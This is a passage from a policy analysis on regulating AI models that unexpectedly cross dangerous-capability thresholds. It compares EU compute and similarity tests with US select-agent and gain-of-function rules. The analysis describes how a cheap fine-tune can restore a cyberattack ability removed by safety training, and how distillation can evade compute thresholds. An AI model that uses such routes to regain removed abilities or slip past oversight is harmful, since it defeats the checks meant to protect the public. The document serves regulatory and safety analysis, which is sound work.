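A law could cover models based only on their capabilities, regardless of which model they were derived from. The Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk works this way, because the test is whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, not how much compute was used to train it. The provider's extra duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

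The power suits a distilled model that matches its teacher at nearly everything, but it suits a narrow specialist less well. A small model that is excellent at writing exploits but poor at most other tasks is not obviously equivalent to the most advanced models, even if it is as dangerous. A test meant to cover such specialists would have to specify the dangerous ability, as developers' own capability thresholds do.

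Testing can also establish how far a modified model differs from the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, sets out two approaches. An assessor can either compare the two models' capability profiles or answers to individual questions, or use proxies such as the compute and data used for the change.

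Direct comparison is better evidence, but an average can hide a large change in a dangerous ability. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 50 of them about cyberattacks. A fine-tune raises the model's score on those 50 from zero to 80% and changes nothing else. Only 40 answers differ, or 0.4% of the total, so the fine-tuned model looks almost identical to the original. The assessor therefore has to compare the dangerous abilities separately.

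A measured test also depends on somebody running it. The owner of a small fine-tune may have no testers and may not want to hire any, and a regulator can't examine every model on a public download site.

### Similarity to a model already assessed

Developers often release several versions of a model that differ only slightly, and repeating the full assessment for each would waste skilled testers' time. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore lets signatories treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have assessed and found acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. It also must not introduce a new kind of risk scenario or differ from the reference model in any known way that could be expected to increase the risk.

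A signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators for a model that qualifies. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. These exemptions make sense for a compressed copy that scores slightly lower than the original on every test.

An unexpected crossing undermines the comparison because it shows that the reference model was never as safe as the signatory thought. Suppose Heron's developer had released three smaller models because they were similar to an older model, and a better test then showed that the older model could build cyberattacks. All three would lose their basis for approval at once. The Code gives the signatory six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it had skipped, so a finding on June 14 would give it until mid-December. That is a long time to wait when three released models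 may share a dangerous ability, so the signatory should test each of them for that ability immediately and leave the rest of the assessment for later.

### The four tests applied to Egret

Egret is a smaller imaginary model. It has 500 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer sold access to Egret for several months before a better test showed that it could build cyberattacks unaided. The developer then trained it further to remove the ability, saw it fail the same test, and published the altered weights.

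One person who downloads them fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens about software exploits, and the ability returns. The fine-tune takes

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) = 1.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 0.0005% of Egret's training compute. The Commission's threshold is one-third of that training compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fine-tuner could repeat the fine-tuning more than 66,000 times without reaching it. The lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for fine-tuners who don't know Egret's training compute, makes no practical difference.

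While the original Egret was on sale, a rival collected 240 billion tokens of its answers. The rival uses them to further train a free model of 70 billion parameters, which also learns to build cyberattacks. This training takes about 10²³ FLOP. The free model's developer used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rival would have to add a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴, to become the provider of a modified model. It has used about a twentieth of the required amount.

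The student also stays below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines count the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the weights the rival started from, the 10²³ it added, and the compute used to generate non-public training text. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Egret used about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to write the answers. The total is 6.6 × 10²⁴. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Including Egret's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put the student far above the threshold.

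The count includes text that the distiller generates and throws away. If the rival had kept only one answer in 20, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would have applied, even though the student might have been no more dangerous. The rival also can't reliably calculate the total, because it doesn't know how many parameters Egret has.

The table adds a harmless fine-tune that a cookery website made from the altered weights to suggest recipes. The similarity test uses the altered Egret, before anyone fine-tuned it, as the reference.

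| Test | Fine-tune that restores the skill | Distilled student | Recipe fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Covered | Covered if somebody can prove where the answers came from | Covered until shown safe |
| Added compute, above one-third | Missed | Missed | Not covered |
| Measured capability | Covered once tested | Covered once tested | Not covered |
| Similarity to an assessed model | Covered if the comparison includes cyberattacks | Covered if the comparison includes cyberattacks | Not covered |

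California's law and New York's amended law would not cover Egret or any other model in its family, because all of them are below 10²⁶ FLOP. For the same reason, SB 1047 would not have covered them either. If Egret had been large enough for SB 1047, the bill would have covered the restored fine-tune as a derivative, but not the student.

Added compute is the easiest test to apply but the worst at finding these two dangers. It's better suited to deciding when a modifier has done enough work that it should be held responsible for the whole model. A test based on descent catches the most, but it also covers harmless models like the recipe website's. If 5,000 people had each published a fine-tune of Egret and a full assessment cost $100,000, assessing them all would cost $500 million, most of it spent on harmless models.

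A rule that combines descent with measured capability would be much cheaper. After a model is found to have crossed the threshold, everyone who knowingly holds a descendant of it would have to run a short test for the ability in question, or let the regulator run it. Only models that fail would need stronger security or restricted access. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per test, testing 5,000 descendants would cost $5 million. A cheap test would miss some dangerous models, so versions trained to lose the ability should have to pass a harder one.

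### When the descendant belongs to someone else

The developer is clearly responsible for versions it makes and keeps. Responsibility for a customer's fine-tune depends largely on who holds the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. Many companies let customers train a model through an online service without receiving a copy. In that case, Egret's developer could legally be the modifier, even though the customer chose the data. This makes practical sense because the developer can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and switch it off.

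A customer that receives a copy of the weights is better placed to protect them, but it needs to know about the danger. The AI Act requires providers to tell companies that build products on their models what the models can and can't do, and to keep that information up to date. A developer that learns its model can build cyberattacks would arguably have to tell these companies. A law on unexpected crossings should make this duty explicit and set a deadline, because a hospital that uses the model to write letters can't be expected to guess that it has become a security risk.

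Someone who downloads Egret's weights and restores the skill controls the result and should be responsible for it, but under the one-third rule that person doesn't have a provider's duties. The Commission's reason for the rule is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the developer should consider the effects of small ones in its own risk assessment. On this reading, Egret's developer should have tried a 50-million-token fine-tune before publishing the altered weights. It would have learned within days that the ability came back, while it could still keep the weights private.

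A duty on every downloader would be hard to enforce. A regulator could more easily require the sites that host model weights to pass on warnings and remove versions known to have a restored ability.

The duties are hardest to enforce against companies that distil a model without authorisation. They may be abroad, deny having used the original model, and have deleted the answers they trained the student model on. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The original developer can't secure or test a student model it doesn't possess, so it would be unfair to give the developer those duties.

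The developer does have the account records, though. Collecting 240 billion tokens creates heavy traffic, even when spread over thousands of accounts. At a million tokens a day each, 10,000 accounts would need 24 days. After a finding, the developer could search its records for such patterns, close the accounts and tell the authorities which abilities the answers displayed. A regulator could then test any suspected student model without having to prove where it came from.

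## How the US select agent rules treat a dangerous pathogen found by surprise

US law on dangerous pathogens covers people who discover that they hold something more dangerous than they thought. A hospital laboratory may find plague in a blood sample, or the government may decide that a virus laboratories already store needs special safeguards. In both cases, the laboratory's duties depend mainly on which organism it has, rather than how it obtained it.

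A 2002 law requires the US health department to regulate organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this under 42 CFR Part 73. As of August 18, 2026, *Select Agents and Toxins* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, lists 36 agents that threaten people, including Ebola, ricin and smallpox, and eight that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax. The Agriculture Department has its own lists for plant and animal diseases. For example, eCFR's *VS select agents and toxins* includes foot-and-mouth disease.

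With some exemptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering first. A registration certificate covers one location and particular agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. Everyone with access needs government approval after a security check by the Attorney General. Being able to get hold of an agent counts as access, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval.

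Security requirements depend on the agent. Every registered laboratory needs a written security plan, locked storage and yearly drills. The 13 most dangerous entries, called Tier 1, also need continuing checks on whether staff are suitable, at least three physical barriers, and an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay intruders until they do. The rules for smallpox are stricter still and include a perimeter fence and Top Secret clearance for anyone who handles it unescorted.

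### Plague in a hospital laboratory

Suppose an unregistered hospital laboratory receives a blood sample on March 1, 2027, and on March 4 identifies the bacterium that causes plague, a Tier 1 agent. It must immediately report this to the CDC or the Agriculture Department by telephone, fax or email. It must also tell whoever sent the sample and any other authority the law requires. It must secure the bacteria against theft, loss and release from the moment it identifies them.

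By March 11, seven calendar days after the identification, the laboratory must file a written report and either destroy the bacteria on site or transfer them to a registered laboratory. CDC or the Agriculture Department must authorise the transfer first. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report the package if it is more than 48 hours late. Samples taken from the patient have a separate deadline of seven days after the patient's care ends.

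For most less dangerous agents, only the written report, due within seven days, has a deadline. The list of agents that require an immediate report includes every Tier 1 agent except Nipah virus. The government moved Nipah to Tier 1 in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), but it last amended the reporting section for the group of agents that includes Nipah in 2017. The omission may be deliberate or an oversight.

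A laboratory has longer to dispose of some materials, with 30 days for botulinum toxin and certain staphylococcal toxins and 90 days for samples sent to test its competence. The health department can order a different disposal period, for example if investigators need the culture. The Agriculture Department has matching exemptions for diagnostic laboratories. eCFR's *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins* covers agents that affect both people and animals, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions* (2014) covers plant diseases.

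A laboratory that wants to keep the bacteria has to register. It could hardly complete the security checks and prepare its building within a week, so it would probably send the culture to a registered laboratory and apply to get it back later.

The ban on unregistered possession doesn't mention whether the holder knows it has the agent, so without an exemption the hospital would have been in breach from March 1, when the sample arrived. The regulation therefore exempts diagnostic laboratories that possess a listed agent in a sample, if they report, secure and dispose of it on time. The University of Pennsylvania's safety office, Penn EHRS (2018), tells its laboratories that they need full registration if they don't meet the conditions.

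This arrangement makes sense because a laboratory can't know what is in a sample until it tests it, and public health depends on that testing. If each unexpected plague culture led to a fine, some laboratories would send suspicious samples elsewhere or stop testing before they reached a definite identification. Under the exemption, a laboratory with a positive result only has to make a telephone call, submit a form and give up a culture it probably didn't want.

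The exemption covers only samples that someone presents for diagnosis or to check a diagnostic test. A research laboratory that finds an unlabelled vial of plague in a freezer would have difficulty relying on it, as would a laboratory that made a dangerous organism itself.

### Viruses that laboratories already had

Scientists from CDC and three other institutions rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus to learn why it had killed up to 50 million people. On September 30, 2005, a week before *Science* published their results, CDC called an emergency meeting of the government's advisory committee. According to *Frequently asked questions concerning General Information*, the scientists presented their findings and the committee unanimously recommended listing the virus as a select agent. The listing took effect on October 20.

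In its rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), CDC acknowledged that nobody knew how virulent the virus would be in today's population. It relied on the 1918 deaths and on experiments in mice, eggs and cell cultures. It also skipped the usual public comments before the rule took effect, because delay could endanger the public. CIDRAP News (2005) reported that CDC's director gave the press a similar reason, saying it was logical to regulate the virus immediately because there was still a lot scientists didn't know about it.

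The government reacted quickly, but only after the virus existed. CDC was regulating a virus that its own scientists had helped make, so the people who understood the danger were already talking to the regulator. A private AI developer with a surprising test result has less reason to contact a regulator.

In 2021, CDC listed chimeras of two coronaviruses as select agents. These chimeras, which might not yet have existed, combine genetic material from SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, and SARS-CoV, which causes SARS. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) describes the fear that a chimera might spread like SARS-CoV-2 and be as harmful as SARS-CoV. CDC listed the chimeras even though it could not predict how infectious or virulent they would be and knew of only one registered laboratory interested in making them. It also required its approval before anyone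 made one.

The government has given existing holders very different amounts of time to comply. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) and the current regulation give the dates for SARS-CoV and two viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever.

| Agents | Publication of the rule | Notice of possession | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
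| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | October 20, 2005 | No separate date | Immediately |
| SARS-CoV, Lujo and Chapare viruses | October 5, 2012 | December 4, 2012 | December 4, 2012 if already registered, otherwise April 3, 2013 |
| SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeras | November 17, 2021 | December 17, 2021 | February 15, 2022 |

In 2021, CDC gave laboratories 30 days to report that they had the viruses and 90 days to register and meet the full security requirements. In 2012, laboratories that had never registered had 180 days to comply, while registered ones had 60. The 2005 and 2021 rules both state that they are not retroactive, so a laboratory did not violate them by having one of these viruses before it was listed.

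Registering in advance saves a lot of work. CDC estimated that a registered laboratory would need about an hour and $67 to add the chimeras to its certificate. A medium-sized laboratory registering for the first time would spend about $79,000 in the first year, and estimates for new laboratories ranged from $41,000 to $937,000. Most of the difference between registered and new laboratories presumably comes from security and safety measures that registered laboratories already have.

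### Genes, modified agents and weakened strains

A listed agent stays on the list when someone genetically modifies it, so the regulation applies a version of the descent test to modified organisms. Anyone who wants a modified organism taken off the list must show that it is harmless.

Nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) also count as a select agent, even without the organism, if they can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. In practice this means the genomes of positive-strand RNA viruses, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses*, because these genomes can start an infection by themselves once inside a cell. Genes for a listed toxin count if a cell or a laboratory system can use them to make the toxin.

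Until 2021 these rules had a gap that resembles the problem of distilled models. SARS-CoV-2 was not a select agent, and neither was a single gene from SARS-CoV, because one gene can't produce the virus. So a scientist could move a dangerous trait from a listed virus into an unlisted one, and the result would not count as a modified select agent. CDC closed the gap for this pair of viruses by adding the combination to the list, but it didn't adopt a general rule for dangerous genes that end up in unlisted organisms.

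The holder of a weakened strain can apply in writing, with scientific evidence, to have it excluded from the list. The health department decides whether the strain still poses a severe threat. If the department grants the exclusion, it publishes the decision, and the holder can keep the strain without registering. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. A weakened strain can also stay on the list but outside Tier 1, as the Pasteur strain of anthrax does.

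An excluded strain loses its exclusion if someone manipulates it in a way that "restores or enhances its virulence". The resulting organism comes under the full rules, whoever made it. The duty depends on what the organism can do and begins when virulence returns, so a scientist might trigger it without noticing. The regulation has no separate rule for experiments that only might restore virulence. The safe course is to consult CDC first or do the work in a registered laboratory.

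A rule like this would work better for Egret than the EU's one-third compute threshold. Egret's developer would have had to apply for an exclusion before publishing the version trained to lose its cyberattack ability. The person who later restored that ability would have been subject to the full rules, no matter how little compute the fine-tuning took.

But excluding a weakened pathogen from the rules is risky if someone could easily reverse the weakening. The pathogen regulation doesn't specifically require evidence on this, though the department could presumably take it into account. An AI regulator should require the equivalent evidence for a model, in the form of the trial fine-tune that Egret's developer skipped.

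### Objections from researchers

Scientists have complained that the rules hold back useful work. In *Cranking Up Biosecurity*, Akst reported in 2012 that listing the SARS virus could hamper research. After the 2021 chimera rule, a commenter from academia argued that such listings would gradually slow scientific advances and leave the country less prepared for disease. The commenter also thought existing guidance already covered the chimeras.

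CDC made no changes in response. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2023), it replied that the guidance covered how to handle material that was already regulated, and that guidance documents have no legal force. On the burden, it noted that no laboratory had asked to work with the chimeras by September 7, 2022, so it had seen no compliance costs.

This figure is weak evidence that the rule is harmless. Perhaps nobody wanted to make the viruses, but the registration and prior approval requirements may have deterred researchers who did. A count of applications doesn't measure what is lost when researchers abandon a project. An AI regulator would also struggle to tell whether a security duty had stopped reckless projects or good ones.

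Two other commenters, one from industry, wanted clearer definitions of "chimera" and "virulence factor", so CDC added definitions and examples. But its definition of a virulence factor includes genes that may affect how well a virus infects, spreads, evades immunity or causes disease, which leaves a lot to judgement. CDC can usually name the organism it is regulating, an advantage that AI regulators lack. Here it had to describe a dangerous trait instead, and its definition has some of the vagueness that critics find in capability thresholds.

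A list also can't include a danger that nobody has recognised. SARS emerged in 2002, and the government listed its virus ten years later. Emergency listing partly solves this problem. In 2005 it took only 20 days from the committee's meeting, but somebody still had to bring the virus to the committee. The advantage of a list is that a laboratory with a listed organism knows exactly what its duties are. The government also removes agents when it reviews the list, as it did with herpes B virus in 2012.

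### A seven-day rule for Heron

Suppose a similar rule applied to AI models. When Heron's developer makes its finding on June 14, 2027, it must tell the regulator and secure the weights immediately. By June 21 it must register a facility that meets the required security level, move the weights to one that somebody else has registered, or delete them. If it does all this, it faces no penalty for having held dangerous weights since March 5.

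The immunity would encourage honesty, but less than it does in a hospital. The hospital loses a culture it has little use for, while Heron's developer could lose a model that took months to train and earns its income. An AI law would therefore still need compulsory tests.

The developer also made Heron, so it resembles the scientists who rebuilt the 1918 virus more than a hospital that receives a blood sample. It can plan for danger in a way a hospital can't. A fair version of the rule would give immunity only to developers that had tested on schedule and met a basic security standard from the first checkpoint.

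It is harder to decide when the seven days begin for an AI model than for a pathogen. A laboratory can identify plague with an agreed test and record the date, and experts have already judged that plague is dangerous. Heron's developer has to measure the danger itself, and could delay the start of the period by calling its results preliminary. The law would therefore have to specify which result starts the period, such as failing to show on a specified test that the model is below the threshold.

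Once the regulator had made a finding, it could follow the pathogen list more closely by publishing the digital fingerprints of Heron's weights files. A cloud company or outside tester could then check its storage for those files without judging whether Heron was dangerous. Because a fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, the law would also have to cover modified copies, just as the select agent rules keep modified agents on the list.

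Destroying or transferring weights gives much less assurance than destroying or transferring bacteria. A laboratory that keeps killed material for research has to show with a validated test that nothing in it is still alive. Watching Heron's developer erase a disk doesn't prove that no other copy exists. Sending a file to someone else also leaves the original behind, so the developer would have to delete its own copies, and the regulator could check only those it knew about.

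Growing and storing a pathogen takes skill and equipment that copying a model's weights does not. Still, bacteria multiply, and a dishonest scientist can keep a drop of culture as easily as a dishonest engineer can keep a file. A thief can also steal weights over a network from another continent, and the physical barriers and 15-minute response time for Tier 1 agents would not stop that.

Model weights are in some ways more like a genetic sequence than a virus. The select agent rules cover molecules, not information about them. When CDC listed the 1918 virus, journals had already published its full sequence, and CDC acknowledged that other scientists could use it to rebuild the virus. Rebuilding it would still require laboratories and expertise, and the rules restrict that step. Someone with Heron's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, so a rule that regulated the hardware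 but not the weights would protect much less.

A week is long enough to report the finding and isolate the weights, but not to complete a full security upgrade. The staged deadlines for newly listed viruses suit the upgrade better. If the law used the 2021 periods, the developer would have to report where every copy was by July 14 and meet the full standard by September 12. If it used the longest period from 2012, the deadline for meeting the full standard would be December 11. Until then, the weights would have to stay isolated.

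The alternative, which CDC's cost estimates support, is to register developers before they need registration. A company with an approved high-security facility could quickly add Heron to its certificate. If every developer above a compute threshold had to register such a facility, the seven-day choice would be realistic for most of them.

The pathogen rules are also much stricter about theft than the state AI laws. A laboratory must report a theft immediately, even if it has already recovered the agent, and then check the responsible scientist's entire inventory of listed agents. Under such a rule, Heron's developer would have had to report the May 20 theft immediately after discovering it on June 21.

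The seven-day choice suits outsiders better than developers. Suppose a website that hosts model weights tests an uploaded fine-tune of Egret and finds that the model can build cyberattacks. The site didn't make the model and loses little by giving it up. It could report the model, block downloads, and within a week send the file to the regulator and delete its own copy. Immunity for having hosted the file until then would encourage the site to test its uploads, because it could do so safely, much as hospitals can test blood.

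## What the gain-of-function disputes show about unexpected results

The select agent rules apply once a laboratory has a listed organism. Other US rules are meant to apply earlier, through review of experiments that might create a more dangerous one. Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most of it is uncontroversial. The disputes concern experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do them to learn which natural strains to watch for, or how to weaken a virus for a vaccine.

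A reviewer who wants to stop a dangerous gain-of-function experiment has to predict its result. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The health department (HHS) ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and kill or sicken many of them, and it is enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or virulent. Under both tests, a project that experts honestly expect to be harmless needs no special review, even if its result turns out to be dangerous.

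### The mousepox experiment

Around 2000, Australian scientists were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice, a serious farm pest there. They used mousepox virus as the carrier and added a mouse gene for interleukin-4, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Earlier work suggested that the gene would increase antibody production and weaken the cells that clear viruses.

*Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus* (Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues, 2001) reported that the altered virus overcame some mice's inherited resistance to mousepox. All ten mice in the experimental sample died, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. Even with such a small sample, that result puts the death rate above 74% with 95% confidence. The virus also killed more than 60% of mice already vaccinated against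 mousepox.

It's not clear how surprised the scientists should have been. The Federation of American Scientists reports that two of them, Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, knew the gene might produce a lethal virus but believed the mice's resistance would protect them. Some of the team later called the result totally unexpected. Other scientists disagreed, pointing to earlier experiments with interleukin-4 and related viruses, including some by members of the same team. A reviewer asking whether the team could "reasonably anticipate" the result might have answered yes or no.

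Mousepox doesn't infect people, but smallpox is a close relative, and the paper suggested a way to make smallpox resistant to a vaccine. In 2004, partly because of this case, US scientific advisers proposed reviewing experiments that could make vaccines ineffective. The 2014 pause still would not have applied to the mousepox work, because it covered only three kinds of virus. The 2017 framework would not have applied either, because it was concerned with pandemics in humans.

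### The ferret studies and the fight over publishing them

In 2011, two teams made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the H5N1 strain could acquire this ability in nature. The team engineered some mutations into the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret so that it could evolve further. The resulting virus spread without direct contact, and as few as five mutations were enough, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012). No ferret that caught the virus through the air died, and the antiviral drug oseltamivir still worked against it. The second team, at the University of Wisconsin, used a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain.

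This was less surprising than the mousepox result, since the Dutch team, led by Ron Fouchier, had set out to test this possibility. The hard decisions came afterwards. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for what was meant to be 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals had published the papers in full by June.

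The Dutch government meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence, because he already had one and so no longer had a legal interest in the question. Export law was an awkward tool here, as it was for Fable 5. It gave the government only one chance to act, before publication, because a licence requirement could not make the mutations secret again.

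The moratorium had a similar limit. It prevented new experiments for a year, but the viruses were already in freezers and the researchers already knew their results.

### A tenfold limit in the EcoHealth grant

A funder that doesn't want to rely entirely on a forecast can let an experiment begin and require it to stop if it produces a specified result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried this with EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that studied how animal viruses reach people. In May 2014, NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, gave EcoHealth a grant to study bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of the laboratory work.

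In May 2016, NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its work fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth answered in June that its hybrid viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It offered to stop and report if one grew faster than set benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. NIAID agreed in July that the pause didn't apply and made the offer a condition of the grant, but based the condition on growth alone. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) records how the condition changed in later award notices, which express growth in logs (one log is a factor of ten).

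| Award notice | What had to happen if growth rose by more than one log | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Stop all experiments with the virus and give NIAID the data | The virus that supplied the hybrid's backbone |
| May 2017 | Nothing, because NIH left the condition out by mistake | |
| June 2018 | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need review | Wild-type strains |

The researchers made hybrids of a bat coronavirus called WIV1 by giving it the spike proteins that other bat coronaviruses use to enter cells. They then infected mice that had the human version of the protein these spikes attach to. Mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with WIV1. In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) called this "an unexpected result" and said EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. NIH had not sent the project for review under the 2017 framework because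 nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were genetically too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

NIH learned of the result, or at least recognised its importance, from a progress report that EcoHealth submitted on August 3, 2021. The report had been due in September 2019. EcoHealth says it uploaded the report in July 2019 but the website locked it out when NIH renewed the grant. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that EcoHealth had started a draft that month, but found no evidence of a full upload. NIH's rules required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but it waited almost two years.

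The two sides also disagreed about whether the virus had crossed the limit. NIH concluded that growth had probably risen more than tenfold. EcoHealth replied that the experiment had counted copies of the viral genome, a count that includes dead and incomplete viruses. Virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious particles, which nobody had done here. EcoHealth added that the difference appeared only early in the infection, that the experiment used few mice, and that nobody had repeated it.

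These are fair scientific objections, and the condition didn't settle them because it never specified how to measure growth. But they are better reasons for NIAID to order a second experiment than for EcoHealth not to alert NIAID. The condition was meant to let somebody outside the project decide whether an ambiguous result mattered.

EcoHealth also argued in its defence that it had already described the same experiment in its previous annual report, in April 2018, and had discussed that report with NIH in July. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments. If EcoHealth is right, the experiment took place in the year when the award notice contained no condition. However, NIAID's 2016 letter had set one, and HHS maintains that it still applied. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notice, but they also found that NIH had never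 explained how quickly EcoHealth had to act or by what procedure.

The original laboratory notebooks might have shown whether there were one or two experiments. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021, after it had already ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth didn't have the notebooks, and the institute never supplied them, which EcoHealth blamed on political tension. But EcoHealth's agreement with the institute had also lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. NIH (2022) ended the Wuhan part of the grant for breaches that no extra conditions could fix.

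HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, it barred the charity and its former president, Peter Daszak, from receiving such funding for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025). The penalty was severe, but it came more than five years after the work it concerned.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

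In October 2022, Boston University scientists posted a preprint about a virus that combined the original SARS-CoV-2 with the spike of the Omicron variant. They wanted to know whether Omicron made people less ill because of its spike. If so, the university explained, the hybrid should have caused disease about as mild as Omicron's.

A hybrid virus made at Boston University from the original COVID strain and Omicron's spike protein killed 80% of infected mice. Omicron killed none, and Sobey reports in *Boston University COVID researchers combine omicron spike protein with original virus* that the original strain killed 100%. The university argued that this was not gain-of-function research because it had not made the original strain more dangerous. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, which was then in circulation, and noted that the hybrid also escaped the immunity that vaccines provide.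 Both comparisons are correct, so a rule can't settle the dispute unless it specifies which parent virus to use as the baseline.

The university's biosafety committee and a city health board had approved the work, but NIAID had not reviewed it. When asked whether the team should have told the institute, NIAID official Emily Erbelding said "We wish that they would have, yes", according to Slashdot's *Boston University Researchers' Testing of Lab-Made Version of COVID-19 Draws Government Scrutiny*. The 2017 framework applied only to HHS-funded work, and the preprint listed five NIH grants. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied to NIH that three of the grants were unrelated to the study and that the other two had paid for equipment. The university says it funded the research itself.

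So the dispute over whether the work needed approval was partly about who had paid for it, which has no bearing on how dangerous the virus was. Even a federally funded experiment might not have needed approval. CBS News reports that Food and Drug Administration scientists had made similar hybrids that summer to help design weakened vaccines, and that the agency had judged their work to be outside the framework.

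### From a funding pause to a ban

The government spent the following years rewriting the rules. A 2024 policy would have combined the oversight of risky pathogen research and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days (by September 2).

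The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy. It is dated July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28, almost 11 months late. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on the possible consequences of the research.

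The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could significantly harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, defeating a vaccine, and changing which species the agent infects. Because the definition includes "achieves," an experiment can now become dangerous gain-of-function research through its result, even if no one expected that result. If the work may meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility over a failure to "recognize and report" an unanticipated case.

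This fixes the missing deadline in EcoHealth's grant. "May meet" is also a low standard of proof, close to OpenAI's "cannot rule out", and the penalty for failing to recognise a result applies to careless scientists as well as dishonest ones. But the policy has no numerical limit like the tenfold one and doesn't specify a baseline, so the two sides in Boston could have the same argument again. Reporting a result could end the project, and the policy offers no leniency for doing so promptly, so scientists have the same reason as AI developers not to test too closely.

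Research that merely could produce one of the outcomes needs clearance from a new independent body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls into neither. Agencies have until January 16, 2027 to issue their guidance, and funding for such research stays suspended until the guidance and the review system are in place.

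The policy still depends mainly on federal money. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must look for risky work funded by others, but only has to report it once a year. The 24-hour duty seems to cover only federally funded projects, so an unexpected result like Boston's could go unreported for months. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and it states that stopping all such research would require a statute.

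### Too little oversight or too much

People who want stricter rules distrust the forecasters. A scientist decides whether a project needs review, and the scientist's employer and funder both want the project to go ahead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using subjective interpretations of earlier policies to evade oversight. Some critics of gain-of-function research doubted the administration too. After the administration missed its own deadline, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

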